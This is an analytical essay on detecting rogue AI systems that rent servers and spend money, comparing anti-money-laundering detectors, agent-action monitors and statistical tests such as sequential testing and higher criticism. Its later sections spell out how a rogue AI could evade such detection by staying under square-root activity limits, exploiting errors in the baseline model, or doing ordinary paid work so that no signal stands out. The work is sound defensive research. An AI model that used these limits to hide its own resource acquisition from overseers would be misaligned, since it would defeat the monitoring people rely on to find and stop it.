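To show that fewer than one account in a million is rogue, auditors would have to check 3 million accounts and find no rogue ones. At $500 each, this would cost $1.5 billion, and 100 investigators would need 167 years. A more affordable 3,000 audits would show only that the rate is below one in 1,000, which could still mean up to 100,000 rogue accounts among 100 million. For a precision of 10%, the required likelihood ratio would be about 111 if the true rate were one in 1,000, and 111,000 if it were one in a million. The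 audits would not show which rate was closer to the truth, because the rule of three gives only an upper limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody saw in the trial look more common than it is.

The audits must also be random and fully reliable. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an audit recognises only half of the rogue accounts it examines, the limit doubles to 6/n and 6 million audits are needed instead of 3 million. An audit that only checked identities would miss every rogue AI that uses a real customer's account. If auditors wrongly called one legitimate account in 10,000 rogue, 3 million audits would produce about 300 false findings, compared with three real ones at a base rate of one in a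 million.

A much smaller audit can measure what share of a detector's alerts are correct. If investigators check 300 randomly chosen alerts and find no rogue account, they can be 95% confident that the detector's precision is below 1%. If the detector raised 100,000 alerts, at most about 1,000 of them point to rogue accounts. If it also catches at least half of all rogue accounts, the population contains at most about 2,000, or one in 50,000. A random sample of the whole population would have to include 150,000 accounts to support the same conclusion.

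The saving depends on the assumed detection rate, and nobody can measure the actual rate without confirmed cases. A company could run test agents that imitate a rogue AI's purchases and count how many its detector flags, but a real rogue AI might behave differently.

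## What fraud, money-laundering and abuse detection achieves

Banks and cloud companies have searched for rare dishonest customers for much longer than anyone has searched for rogue AI. Their results give a rough idea of the likelihood ratios that a detector of rogue resource acquisition might reach. But calculating a likelihood ratio requires both a detection rate and a false-positive rate, and the few organisations that publish both mostly tested their detectors on artificial data.

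### How a bank's alert becomes a report

Money laundering means hiding the origin of illegal money, often through a series of payments that look legitimate. Many banks watch for it with fixed rules about the size, frequency and origin of payments. When a payment matches a rule, an analyst looks into it and may ask the customer to explain. If the analyst still finds it suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. In the United States, these reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose mission includes collecting, analyzing and distributing financial intelligence (*Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

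Financial institutions filed 4.7 million reports in the year to September 2024, or about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* puts the following year's total at 4.8 million. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) reports just over 4.1 million for the calendar year 2025, up 8% on 2024. The last two periods overlap by nine months, so timing can hardly explain the gap of 700,000. The two sources probably count corrected or follow-up reports differently.

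A few large companies do much of this work. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* attributes about 45% of reports to the ten biggest filers, an average of more than 200,000 each.

Analysts dismiss most alerts before they become reports. The usual estimate, that 90 to 95% of alerts are false, rests on weak sources. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) cites two publications from 2019, one of them by Oracle, which sells software for monitoring payments. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* says "as high as 95%" and cites a qualitative study of opinions in the industry. Neither report gives the counts behind the estimate. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, published survey counts from 19 banks. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

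These figures describe the share of alerts that are wrong, not the share of honest customers who trigger one. To convert them into a likelihood ratio, one has to assume what share of accounts are used to launder money. *Project Hertha* considers 1% realistic, or odds of 1 to 99 before any alert. If 5 to 10% of alerts are right, the odds after an alert are between 1 to 19 and 1 to 9, so the likelihood ratio is between 5 and 11. If only 0.1% of accounts were used to launder money, the same alerts would have a ratio of between 53 and 111. The likelihood ratio of the banks' rules is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, even if the estimate of false alerts is correct.

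Neither a dismissed alert nor a report proves whether the customer was guilty. Regulators can punish a bank for missing a launderer, so banks tend to report too much. The BIS Innovation Hub describes this defensive reporting as a drain on public resources and estimates that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money.

The number of reports investigators use is even harder to determine. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* notes that users searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, and that 90% of the partners FinCEN surveyed called the data valuable. Neither figure shows what share of reports investigators used, because one search can return many reports or none. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of a bank's reports. If that share applied to all 640,000 reports, about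 one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. Investigators can read a report without contacting the bank, so the share they use is probably higher than 4%.

False alerts take up analysts' time and lead some banks to drop whole groups of customers they consider risky. The BIS Innovation Hub cites the director of a large bank who told a regulator that a single manual review eliminates the economic benefit of having an ordinary customer. A cloud company that had to investigate its agent-run accounts might similarly decide that small customers with agents were not worth keeping.

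### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, runs an Innovation Hub that tests new technology for them. The hub's *Project Aurora* tested how much more money laundering a detector could find if it saw payments at many banks instead of one. No reliably labelled real payment data was available, so the project simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses that used 29 financial institutions in six countries.

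The project added two kinds of laundering to this data. In the first, money from one source spreads through layers of accounts and comes together again at the end, with helpers at each layer keeping a small share. In the second, called smurfing, launderers split the money into amounts too small for banks to have to report.

The project then compared fixed rules with four machine-learning models, testing each on payments from a single institution, from a whole country and from all six countries. Using data from one institution at a time, the rules caught up to 25% of the launderers, and machine-learning models caught more than twice as many. A graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts as well as from each account's own activity, had the best result, catching about 80% with data from all six countries.

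Most of the models trained on labelled cases also produced fewer false positives than the rules, by about 40% when both used one institution's data and about 75% with a national view. The project tested ways to combine data without exposing customers' details, such as by calculating on encrypted payments. The best of these found three times as many launderers as the single-institution rules, with 80% fewer false positives.

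*Project Aurora* doesn't report what share of legitimate customers its detectors flagged, so its results show only how much the likelihood ratio (the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate) improved. Tripling the detection rate and cutting the false-positive rate to a fifth multiplies the ratio by 15. If a bank whose alerts are right 5% of the time improved its ratio that much, about 44% of its alerts would be right. In another arrangement, each institution kept its payment data and shared only what its model had learned. This doubled detection and cut false positives by 40%, which multiplies the ratio by about 3.3.

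Real banks would probably gain less. The simulated data had no missing fields, all institutions recorded payments in the same format, and the launderers' methods did not change. The project did not tune its models, so better ones may be possible. But it tested only two families of laundering, chosen because they suit a detector that analyses networks. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* page, updated in July 2025, announces a second phase that will include real-world experiments.

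A rogue AI might also benefit from the divisions between companies, since its server company, model provider and bank each see only part of what it does. But *Project Aurora*'s gains came from following money through chains of accounts. An agent that pays two suppliers with one bank card creates no such chain, so the method would be more useful against a system that had opened many accounts and moved money between them.

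### Project Hertha

*Project Hertha*, which the Innovation Hub ran with the Bank of England, is more useful for this comparison because its results can be converted into likelihood ratios. It simulated a year of payments in one country, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight banks. The simulation included 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, which involved one per cent of the accounts.

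The project compared what banks and the operator of a payment system can detect. A bank knows its customers and sees everything they do with it, including cash withdrawals. The operator sees payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded identifiers of the sender and receiver for each payment. The project trained the models on the first nine months of data and tested them on the last three. In the main comparison, each detector flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest.

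Banks found 44% of the illicit accounts and the payment system found 39%. When banks also used the payment system's risk scores, they found 49%. The improvement was small overall but larger for schemes that involved many accounts at different banks. Banks got the best results when they used past investigations to learn where the payment system's scores were reliable. Relying on those scores alone would have made their detection worse.

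*Project Hertha* defines "false positive rate" as the share of alerts that are wrong. This table uses the definition from earlier sections, the share of legitimate accounts flagged, with rates calculated from the project's published results.

| Detector | Illicit accounts found | Legitimate accounts flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision in the standard example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks alone | 44% | 0.57% | 78 | 1 in 13,000 |
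| Payment system alone | 39% | 0.62% | 63 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Banks with the payment system's scores | 49% | 0.52% | 95 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Payment system, flagging only the riskiest 0.2% | 19% | 0.01% | 1,900 | 1 in 530 |
| Payment system, without labelled cases | 6% | 0.95% | 6 | 1 in 160,000 |

The most encouraging result is in the fourth row, where the payment system flagged only the riskiest 0.2% of accounts. 95% of its alerts were right, but it missed about four fifths of the illicit accounts. A detector with the same error rates would flag 19 of the 100 rogue accounts in the standard example, along with about 10,000 legitimate ones. With the costs invented in the previous section, this performance would justify reviewing all the flagged accounts but not freezing them.

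The last row comes from a model that flagged unusual accounts without being trained on any labelled cases. It found 6% of the illicit accounts, while the model trained on labelled cases found 39%. A detector for rogue AI would also have to start with few or no labelled cases.

The project also tested the models on schemes that were not in their training data. The model trained on seven types of laundering found 31% of the accounts involved in the other three, while the model without labelled cases found 5%. Training on known schemes therefore helped detect new ones, but the new schemes resembled the known ones. One used the same kind of network as a known scheme, and all three shared warning signs with known schemes, such as large cash deposits, new accounts that suddenly changed their behaviour or large sums passing between the same people. A rogue AI that paid for a server each month and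 did nothing else unusual would have less in common with the training cases.

Detectors would probably do worse outside the simulation for two other reasons. Experts designed the laundering schemes, so the detectors were tested on what experts think launderers do. The data also included no business accounts, although the legitimate customers most likely to resemble a rogue AI are small companies that rent servers.

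Companies that sell fraud detection can test their products on real customers, but they publish less. Feedzai says that banks using its technology found 44% more fraud in their riskiest sessions without more false positives, according to Biometric Update's *Feedzai adds AI agent detection to digital banking fraud prevention*. If the false-positive rate stayed the same, the likelihood ratio in those sessions rose by 44%, but Feedzai doesn't say what the ratio was before. Its chief product officer also warned that personal and malicious agents "can look very similar".

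### Trial accounts opened in bulk

For years, cloud companies have dealt with software that acquires compute dishonestly. Many offer new customers free trials, and some people open large numbers of trial accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the company's expense. In 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a group it called Automated Libra. The group's software opened accounts at several cloud services, got past the puzzles meant to stop programs from signing up, and started mining. At its peak, the software created three to five accounts a minute on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. Unit 42 linked the group to more than 130,000 accounts.

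Automated Libra is one of the closest precedents for a rogue AI that rents its own servers, because software ran nearly all of the operation. But it left two signs that a rogue AI paying for a single account would not. It needed many accounts because each trial was small, and accounts that one program opens in quick succession tend to resemble one another. It also left bills unpaid, which companies notice.

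The group was also far more common than rogue AI is in the standard example. If 130,000 of 100 million accounts belonged to such a group, a detector with a ratio of 78, like the banks' in *Project Hertha*, would have a precision of about 9%. With 100 rogue accounts, its precision is 1 in 13,000.

Unit 42 could count only the accounts it found, so its report doesn't show what share of abusive accounts the cloud companies caught. The large cloud companies also don't appear to publish current detection and false-positive rates for this kind of abuse. Heroku, a hosting service that Automated Libra had used, ended its free plans in November 2022 after complaining about the effort of managing fraud and abuse. This removed the reason for opening thousands of free accounts, but it did nothing to stop abuse by paying customers.

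### Workers with false identities

A rogue AI that earned its own money would probably do so under a false name. North Korea has used false identities to place thousands of technology workers in remote jobs at foreign companies. The workers pose as Americans or other foreigners and send much of their pay to the North Korean government.

Identity checks often failed to stop these workers, because many of them used real people's details. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 reported hiring one of them as a software engineer. He passed four video interviews and a background check, using a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. As soon as he received his work laptop, someone began loading malicious software onto it. The company's security software detected this, and staff cut off the laptop the same evening.

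In that case, the worker's behaviour exposed what the identity check had missed. But a worker who only did the job and collected the salary would not have set off the same alarm. Christina Chapman of Arizona kept laptops in her home for North Korean workers so that employers would think the workers were in the United States. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme involved 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million over about three years. Many of those employers evidently saw little wrong with the work. As the earlier example of unnoticed AI systems suggests, the publicly known cases probably overrepresent workers who also tried to steal data or install software.

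Information from other victims can help too. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken reported in 2025 that a job applicant's email address matched one on a list that other companies had linked to North Korean hackers after identifying earlier cases. Kraken continued the interviews to learn about his methods, and he struggled when asked to prove where he lived.

None of these reports gives figures for how many honest applicants the same checks would have flagged, so no likelihood ratio can be calculated. The cases suggest that checking a name is of limited use when it belongs to a real person, and that good behaviour at work reveals little about who receives the pay.

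### Monitors that read what an agent does

Money-laundering detectors analyze payments, while some newer monitors check an AI agent's actions one at a time. *StepShield* is a benchmark that tests such monitors on agents that write and run code, and the best detector on it has a likelihood ratio of about 17.

The benchmark started with 127 patterns of misbehaviour, drawn from security databases, reported incidents and what some of the researchers had seen agents do at work. AI models then wrote pairs of agent runs. In one run the agent completes its task properly, and in the other it departs from the task at a marked step, for example by mining cryptocurrency or giving itself extra permissions. The main test used 108 rogue and 108 clean runs based on patterns the researchers had kept out of development.

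| Detector | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 1.1 |
| 23 categories of forbidden behaviour | 24.1% | 25.0% | 1.0 |
| Text patterns, with an AI model for unclear cases | 75.9% | 44.4% | 1.7 |
| AI model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 |
| AI model (o4-mini) | 88% | 0.9% | nearly 100 |

The first two detectors were almost worthless, although the first caught 86% of the rogue runs. The second caught no cases of resource hijacking, which includes unauthorised use of processors. The AI model in the fourth row did well in this category, and all its hijacking detections came within three steps of the agent's first wrong action.

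The o4-mini result looks much better than the rest, but it depends on a single false alarm among 108 clean runs. With so few runs, the actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 5%, and the likelihood ratio anywhere from 17 to several thousand.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of clean runs. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, GPT-4.1-mini flagged about 62% of the rogue runs and 36.4% of the clean ones, a ratio of 1.7. *StepShield* attributes this weaker result to clean runs in the larger set that were artificially hard for this detector, and treats the smaller set as the fairer test. That may be right, but a real monitor would also face hard cases. With the larger set's rates and the benchmark's 8.1% base rate, precision would be about 13% instead of 60%.

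*StepShield* also uses "rogue" for any agent that departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. Most such agents would still have a principal who could stop them. The monitor also needs to read each action before the agent carries it out. The company running the agent can arrange this, and an inference provider might do part of it, but a bank or server company sees only the resulting payments and machines.

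### Why finding agents is not enough

A detector can also look for agents in general, whatever they are doing. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested their open-source program Agent Detector, which searches a company's Windows computers for agents that the IT department has not approved.

The main difficulty is that an agent's activity closely resembles that of ordinary software. Like an agent, a software installer or an administrator's script keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for a program that behaves like an agent but connects to a service with no AI. Agent Detector therefore checks which service a program connects to, using a list of 184 entries for AI services. It combines this with evidence from settings, installed software and the computer's record of programs it has run.

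The test used 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, each run five times on one computer. Two simpler detectors that relied only on behaviour flagged every twin. Agent Detector flagged none, and it detected each agent in most of its runs. It was less reliable for agents that were active only some of the time, detecting them in about one scan in three, and it missed agents that contacted a model through an unlisted relay.

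These results can't support a useful likelihood ratio. Even if Agent Detector flagged none of the nine harmless workloads, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 28%. Running the same workloads five times doesn't help much, because it tests no new kinds of harmless software. Canale and Soulis consider the test too small to rank detectors.

Even a perfect detector of agents would not distinguish rogue agents from legitimate ones. In the standard example, agents run all 100 million accounts, so the detector would flag every account and have a likelihood ratio of 1. If the company also had 900 million accounts that only people used, the detector would rule those out and have a ratio of 10, but investigators would still have to find the 100 rogue accounts among the remaining 100 million. The ratio would fall as people switched to agents, reaching 2 once agents ran half of all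 accounts.

An unapproved agent also usually has a principal, the employee who installed it. Agent Detector shows this employee a notice and records that they acknowledged it. An agent that no employee recognised would deserve more attention. A company can ask its staff about such an agent more easily than a cloud company can ask millions of customers.

### The shortage of confirmed cases

Fraud detectors improve because cardholders report strange payments. These reports give banks thousands of confirmed cases, or labels, from which a model can learn. A rogue AI that paid its bills would cause nobody a financial loss, so nobody would have a loss to report and banks would not get labels this way.

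Money laundering is a closer comparison than card fraud in this respect, because launderers' customers and banks may have no reason to complain. Banks get most of their labels from their own investigations, so a model trained on those labels partly learns to predict what analysts find suspicious. Even so, banks can draw on millions of past reports. *Project Hertha*'s simulated data contained about 18,000 illicit accounts, all correctly labelled, and its detectors still missed about half or more of them when flagging 1% of all accounts.

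A handful of confirmed cases would be too few even to measure a detector's detection rate. If investigators confirmed five rogue systems and a detector had flagged all five, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 55%. They would need 59 cases, all of them flagged, to be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of rogue systems. The confirmed cases would also probably be the easiest to find.

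The BIS Innovation Hub suggests that a payment system without labels could start by flagging unusual accounts and keeping the results of the investigations, generating artificial cases with experts' help, or getting confirmed cases from banks and the police. Flagging unusual accounts would be a slow way to collect cases of rogue AI, because with a ratio of 6 in the standard example, investigators would review about 160,000 accounts for each case they found.

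Artificial cases are easier to produce. Test agents that imitate a rogue AI's purchases could supply records to train and test a detector, though the imitation might be poor. *StepShield* used artificial runs partly because real ones were too rare for statistics, and its best-known result changed tenfold with a different set of artificial runs.

Real incidents would be more informative, but those of 2026 are of limited help here. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' machines, and the agents that Alibaba was training used processors they already had. Neither group is known to have rented and paid for a server. A detector of resource acquisition would most need examples of purchases by a rogue AI, and there still seem to be no publicly confirmed ones.

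## Combining weak signals, and systems that avoid standing out

Most of the detectors described so far have likelihood ratios below 100, while a precision of 10% in the standard example requires a ratio of about 111,000. A company could try to reach that ratio by combining several weak signals. Their likelihood ratios multiply if the signals are independent, meaning that among rogue accounts, and separately among legitimate ones, showing one signal doesn't change an account's chance of showing another.

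Suppose three warning signs each appear on 50% of rogue accounts and 0.5% of legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of 100. If the signs are independent, 12.5% of rogue accounts and one in 8 million legitimate accounts show all three. The combined likelihood ratio is 100 × 100 × 100, or 1 million, which offsets the base rate. Among the 100 million accounts, about a dozen rogue ones and a dozen legitimate ones would show all three signs, so about half of the flagged accounts would be rogue.

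Requiring all three signs lowers the detection rate, because most rogue accounts show only one or two. A company can catch some of these accounts by scoring every combination of signs. An absent sign has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, so an account with two of the three signs has a combined ratio of about 5,000. Flagging accounts with two signs would add 37 or 38 rogue accounts and about 7,500 legitimate ones, which might justify a review but not a freeze.

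### When signals share a cause

The gain from combining signs disappears if they tend to occur together on legitimate accounts. Software running an account causes constant activity, forms filled in at inhuman speed, and sessions in which no person takes over, so someone who has seen the first sign learns little from the other two.

The table covers the case where the three signs remain independent among rogue accounts but not among legitimate ones. Each sign alone still has a ratio of about 100.

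| Legitimate accounts | Number showing all three signs | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged account is rogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs are independent | about 12 | 1 million | 1 in 2 |
| Independent, except on 1,000 accounts that always show all three | about 1,000 | about 12,000 | about 1 in 80 |
| Half of the accounts with one sign show the second, and half of those show the third | 125,000 | 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |

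In the last row, the second and third signs add nothing. The middle row is more worrying, because 1,000 accounts are only one in 100,000. A single software company testing its agents on that many accounts could cut the combined ratio by a factor of 80.

A company can count the accounts that show all three signs instead of assuming that the signs are independent. Nearly all accounts are legitimate, so a count of 125,000 instead of a dozen would reveal the common cause. The company can't check rogue accounts this way without confirmed cases, but correlation among their signs would help the detector. If the same half of the rogue accounts showed all three signs, the combined ratio would be four times higher than if the signs were independent.

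Some combinations of signs are more informative than the separate signs suggest. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of a data backup, which is normal in business hours but suspicious at three in the morning if it goes to an outside server. A machine learning engineer they interviewed suggested looking for agents that save less of their work while running more and more code. The agent's operator could see this in its own logs, but a bank or server company usually could not.

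### Evidence that accumulates over time

The company can also gather more evidence by observing the same account for longer. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test, which updates a running likelihood ratio after each observation and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Each day, the company estimates how many times more probable the account's activity that day would be if the account were rogue than if it were legitimate, and multiplies the running ratio by that number. It raises an alert if the ratio passes an upper limit and clears the account if the ratio falls below a lower one.

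The time this takes depends on how far rogue accounts differ from legitimate ones, compared with the ordinary variation from day to day. Statisticians measure that variation in standard deviations. If daily activity follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), about two thirds of days lie within one standard deviation of the average. Let δ be the number of standard deviations by which a rogue account's daily average is shifted. The natural logarithm of the running ratio then rises by an average of δ²/2 a day on a rogue account. Overcoming odds of 1 to 1 million requires a total of 13.8, the natural logarithm of 1 million, so:

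**average days to reach even odds = 27.6 / δ²**

| Daily shift, in standard deviations | Average time to reach even odds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | about 28 days |
| 0.5 | about 110 days |
| 0.1 | about 2,760 days, or seven and a half years |

Halving the shift in a measurement makes the test take four times as long, so detecting a shift of 1 standard deviation takes 28 days and detecting a shift of 0.5 takes 110. In 110 days, a system that doubled its resources every 10 days would have grown about 2,000-fold. Combining four independent measurements, each shifted by 0.5 standard deviations, reduces the time to 28 days because together they provide as much evidence as one shifted by 1.

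If the company's model of legitimate activity is right, a legitimate account has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching a running ratio of 1 million, however long the company watches. So at most about 100 of the 100 million legitimate accounts would ever raise a false alarm, whereas the fixed daily test described earlier could flag up to 31% of them within a year.

An account that becomes rogue later, as might happen if an agent keeps running after its owner dies, is harder to catch. After a year of legitimate activity the running ratio is extremely low, and it could take another year of rogue activity to return to its starting value. The company could stop the ratio from ever falling below that value, but then the lifetime limit on false alarms would no longer hold. With the alert threshold still set at 1 million, the company might get up to about 100 false alarms a day.

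A more basic limit is that one day's activity is rarely independent of the next. A customer with unusual habits today will probably have them tomorrow. Suppose every rogue account has a certain habit, and one legitimate account in 1,000 has it permanently. Longer observation makes the company surer that an account has the habit, but it doesn't help distinguish a rogue account from the 100,000 legitimate accounts that also have it, so the true likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000, even after ten years of data.

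### Linking accounts under common control

If one account provides too little evidence, a company can pool the evidence from several accounts that the same person or system controls. Such accounts may share a payment card, address, device or unusual software, or become active at the same times.

Suppose all 100 rogue accounts in the standard example belong to one system and, for simplicity, every legitimate account also belongs to a group of 100. Then one of about a million groups is rogue, so the odds are again about 1 to 1 million. With a daily shift of 0.1 standard deviations, overcoming these odds would take 2,760 days for a single account but about 28 days for a group, which supplies 100 observations a day.

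But legitimate agents come in linked groups too. A firm that runs 100 agents may pay for them all with one card, rent their servers from one cloud company and install the same software on each. Bollinger and colleagues note that one vendor's agent may serve hundreds of client organisations. A link between accounts may therefore mean only that they share an employer, a supplier or a reseller.

Members of a group also tend to change together, for example when a vendor updates its software. If the correlation between any two of the n accounts in a group is ρ, the group provides only as much evidence as this many independent accounts:

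**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

With a correlation of 0.1, 100 accounts provide as much information as about nine independent ones, so the test takes about 300 days instead of 28. Adding more accounts hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as ten independent ones.

It is unclear how easily investigators could link the accounts of a rogue system that had spread. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues expected such a system to leave network traces like those of a bot swarm. Another pointed out that agents increasingly write their own infrastructure for each deployment, so two copies might share no technical signature.

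Linking accounts is most useful once investigators have confirmed that one is rogue. Suppose 20 other accounts share its payment card and half of them are rogue. Each then has a 50% chance of being rogue before anyone looks at what it does, so behavioral evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 is enough for a precision of 90%. The link still has to be specific, because a stolen card also leads to its innocent owner, and thousands of strangers may use the same hosting company's internet address.

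### Knowing that rogue accounts exist without knowing which they are

A company may be able to tell that some of its accounts are rogue before it can tell which ones. If it expects two accounts to have extremely unusual scores and finds 20, the excess needs explaining, even if no single account is suspicious enough to act on.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, study how to detect effects that are both rare and weak across many measurements. One use they suggest is early warning of a biological attack, when a few of many places report slightly more of some symptom than usual but none yet stands out.

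In the simplest version of their model, each of N accounts has a score. Legitimate scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A share ε of the accounts is rogue, and their scores follow the same curve shifted upwards by τ. Two exponents describe how rare and how weak the effect is:

**ε = N^(−ϑ) and τ = √(2r ln N)**

A higher ϑ means rarer rogue accounts, and a higher r means a stronger shift. In the standard example, N is 100 million and ε is one in a million, so ϑ is 0.75.

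When a rogue AI's accounts are this rare, the evidence is among the most extreme scores, and the average is useless. Raising the scores of 100 accounts by 3 standard deviations each adds 300 to the total of all standardized scores, but the total for 100 million legitimate accounts varies by about 10,000 by chance.

Donoho and Jin's test, called higher criticism, builds on a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist carries out 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring whether the number of significant results is surprisingly high. Donoho and Jin repeat this comparison at every significance level α up to some maximum, such as 50%, and take the largest result:

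**HC = maximum of √N × (share of scores significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))**

A score is significant at level α if a legitimate account would have at most an α probability of scoring that high. The company doesn't need to know in advance how many rogue accounts there are or how far their scores are shifted. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) describes a simulation in which 1,000 of a million scores were shifted by 2 standard deviations. The test's results clearly differed from those for a million unshifted scores, although a shift that small is far from enough to identify which scores were shifted.

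*Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives the boundary for this task and for two harder ones. Below each boundary, no method can do the task once N is large enough. The last two columns apply the paper's formulas to the standard example.

| Task | Minimum r | Minimum r when ϑ = 0.75 | Shift needed when N = 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell whether there are any rogue accounts | ϑ − 1/2 for ϑ between 1/2 and 3/4, then (1 − √(1 − ϑ))² | 0.25 | about 3.0 standard deviations |
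| Identify most of them | ϑ | 0.75 | about 5.3 |
| Identify all of them without error | (1 + √(1 − ϑ))² | 2.25 | about 9.1 |

If there were 1,000 rogue accounts instead of 100, the first two shifts would fall to about 2.1 and 4.8. Higher criticism would then have an advantage over checking whether the highest score is too high. At the standard example's rarity, both methods have the same boundary.

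These boundaries become exact only as N grows without limit. In 2004 Donoho and Jin warned that, close to the boundary, a test may need an enormous number of observations. In the standard example, about two of the 100 million legitimate accounts would score above 5.5. A hundred rogue accounts with a shift of 3 would add an average of 0.6 to that number, too few to notice. With a shift of 4 they would add about seven, and nine accounts instead of the expected two would be good evidence that something is wrong. The other 93 rogue accounts would remain hidden. Lowering the threshold to 4 would catch half of all the rogue accounts, but would also flag about 3,200 legitimate ones.

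Knowing only that rogue accounts exist could still justify more logging and audits, and the company could run the test on records it already has instead of auditing 3 million accounts. But investigators would still have to examine some accounts to find out what caused the excess.

### What a slightly wrong model does to the test

The test depends on knowing how many legitimate accounts have extreme scores, and a company has very little data on these. In the example with a shift of 4, the evidence was seven extra accounts. Suppose one legitimate account in 10,000 varies twice as much as the model assumes. These accounts, 10,000 in total, would put about 30 extra scores above 5.5, four times as many as the rogue accounts. The company would conclude that it had rogue customers even if it had none. An ordinary check of the model would probably miss the error, since it changes the overall standard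 deviation by less than 0.02%.

*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) extends the theory to baselines that don't follow a normal distribution. It proves that what can be detected depends on the likelihood ratio at a particular point in the baseline, which for rare effects lies far out among the unusual scores. A company could therefore use a more realistic curve, but it would need to know the curve's shape in the region where legitimate accounts are scarcest.

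Later work by Donoho and Jin is a partial counterargument. They report that errors in approximating the baseline have a negligible effect on the boundaries if the real effects are rare enough. But this applies to scores that are already close to normal, such as those that summarise many separate measurements. A few erratic customers can keep account scores from being that close to normal.

Their example shows that the choice of baseline matters. They looked for genes whose activity differed between two types of leukaemia. Using a normal baseline, they calculated a probability of about 1 in 20,000 that chance alone would produce so strong a result. They then randomly shuffled each gene's measurements among the patients, which removed any real difference between the two types, and used the shuffled data as the baseline. The probability rose to about 1 in 100, which is much weaker evidence of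 a real difference. A cloud company has no similar way to remove rogue activity from its records, because it doesn't know which customers are rogue.

Strong correlation can also make higher criticism unreliable, as Donoho and Jin point out. An improved version uses the correlations if researchers know them or can estimate them accurately. Accurate estimates would be difficult to get when one update to a popular assistant can shift thousands of scores overnight.

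### How much activity can go unnoticed

The calculations so far assume that a rogue system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is looking for it. A capable system might adapt. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that an agent can escape detection just by looking normal. But looking normal limits what the agent can do.

If legitimate behaviour is stable and the detector models it accurately, the total extra activity that can go unnoticed grows only with the square root of the number of observations. This square-root law follows from the same arithmetic as the sequential test. After n days, a daily shift of δ standard deviations has produced average evidence of nδ²/2. For this to stay below a fixed limit as n grows, δ must shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the total extra activity, n × δ, grows only in proportion to √n.

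For example, if a customer's daily spending has a standard deviation of $100, the detector in the standard example reaches even odds when the extra spending totals about $5,300 over 100 days, or $53 a day. Over 400 days, the total needed is about $10,500, or $26 a day. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent would add $75 a day, and at that rate the detector would reach even odds after about 49 days.

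Under the same law, linking accounts makes their extra spending easier to detect. If nobody connects them, 100 accounts could together spend an extra $530,000 over those 100 days before the detector reached even odds on each. If the detector pools their records and the accounts' daily variations are independent, the limit for the whole group falls to about $53,000.

Researchers first established square-root laws for hidden messages, such as text concealed in a digital image. *Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server* (Jiang, Nain and Towsley, 2021) proves that, in one model of a shared server, the number of jobs an intruder can run unnoticed grows at most with the square root of the number of busy periods the owner observes.

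Their proof assumes that the owner knows precisely how long legitimate jobs take and how much this varies, that the pattern never changes, and that each job's duration is independent of the others. None of this holds for a cloud company whose customers change their habits every month. Suppose the company knows a customer's normal average spending only to within $20 a day. It can't detect a steady extra $20 a day no matter how long it watches, so the extra spending can continue at that rate and the unnoticed total grows in proportion to time, to $2,000 after 100 days and $20,000 after 1,000.

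Jiang and colleagues' model also assumes that the intruder knows what legitimate activity looks like and can watch the owner's jobs arrive and leave. When this assumption fails, the detector benefits. A rogue AI with an account at a cloud company can't see other customers' records and may not know what the company measures, so it could exceed the limit without realising. Which records the owner keeps also matters. Jiang and colleagues cite a related paper in which an owner who knows how long each busy period lasted can hold the number of unnoticed jobs to a limit that doesn't grow with time.

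### Rogue systems that do ordinary useful work

The square-root law limits how far a system can depart from normal behaviour, but a rogue AI might not need to depart from it at all. It could transcribe recordings for paying customers, charge the usual price, pay its bills and rent the same kind of servers as any small transcription firm. Every signal would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so their product would also be 1, however many signals the company combines and however long it waits.

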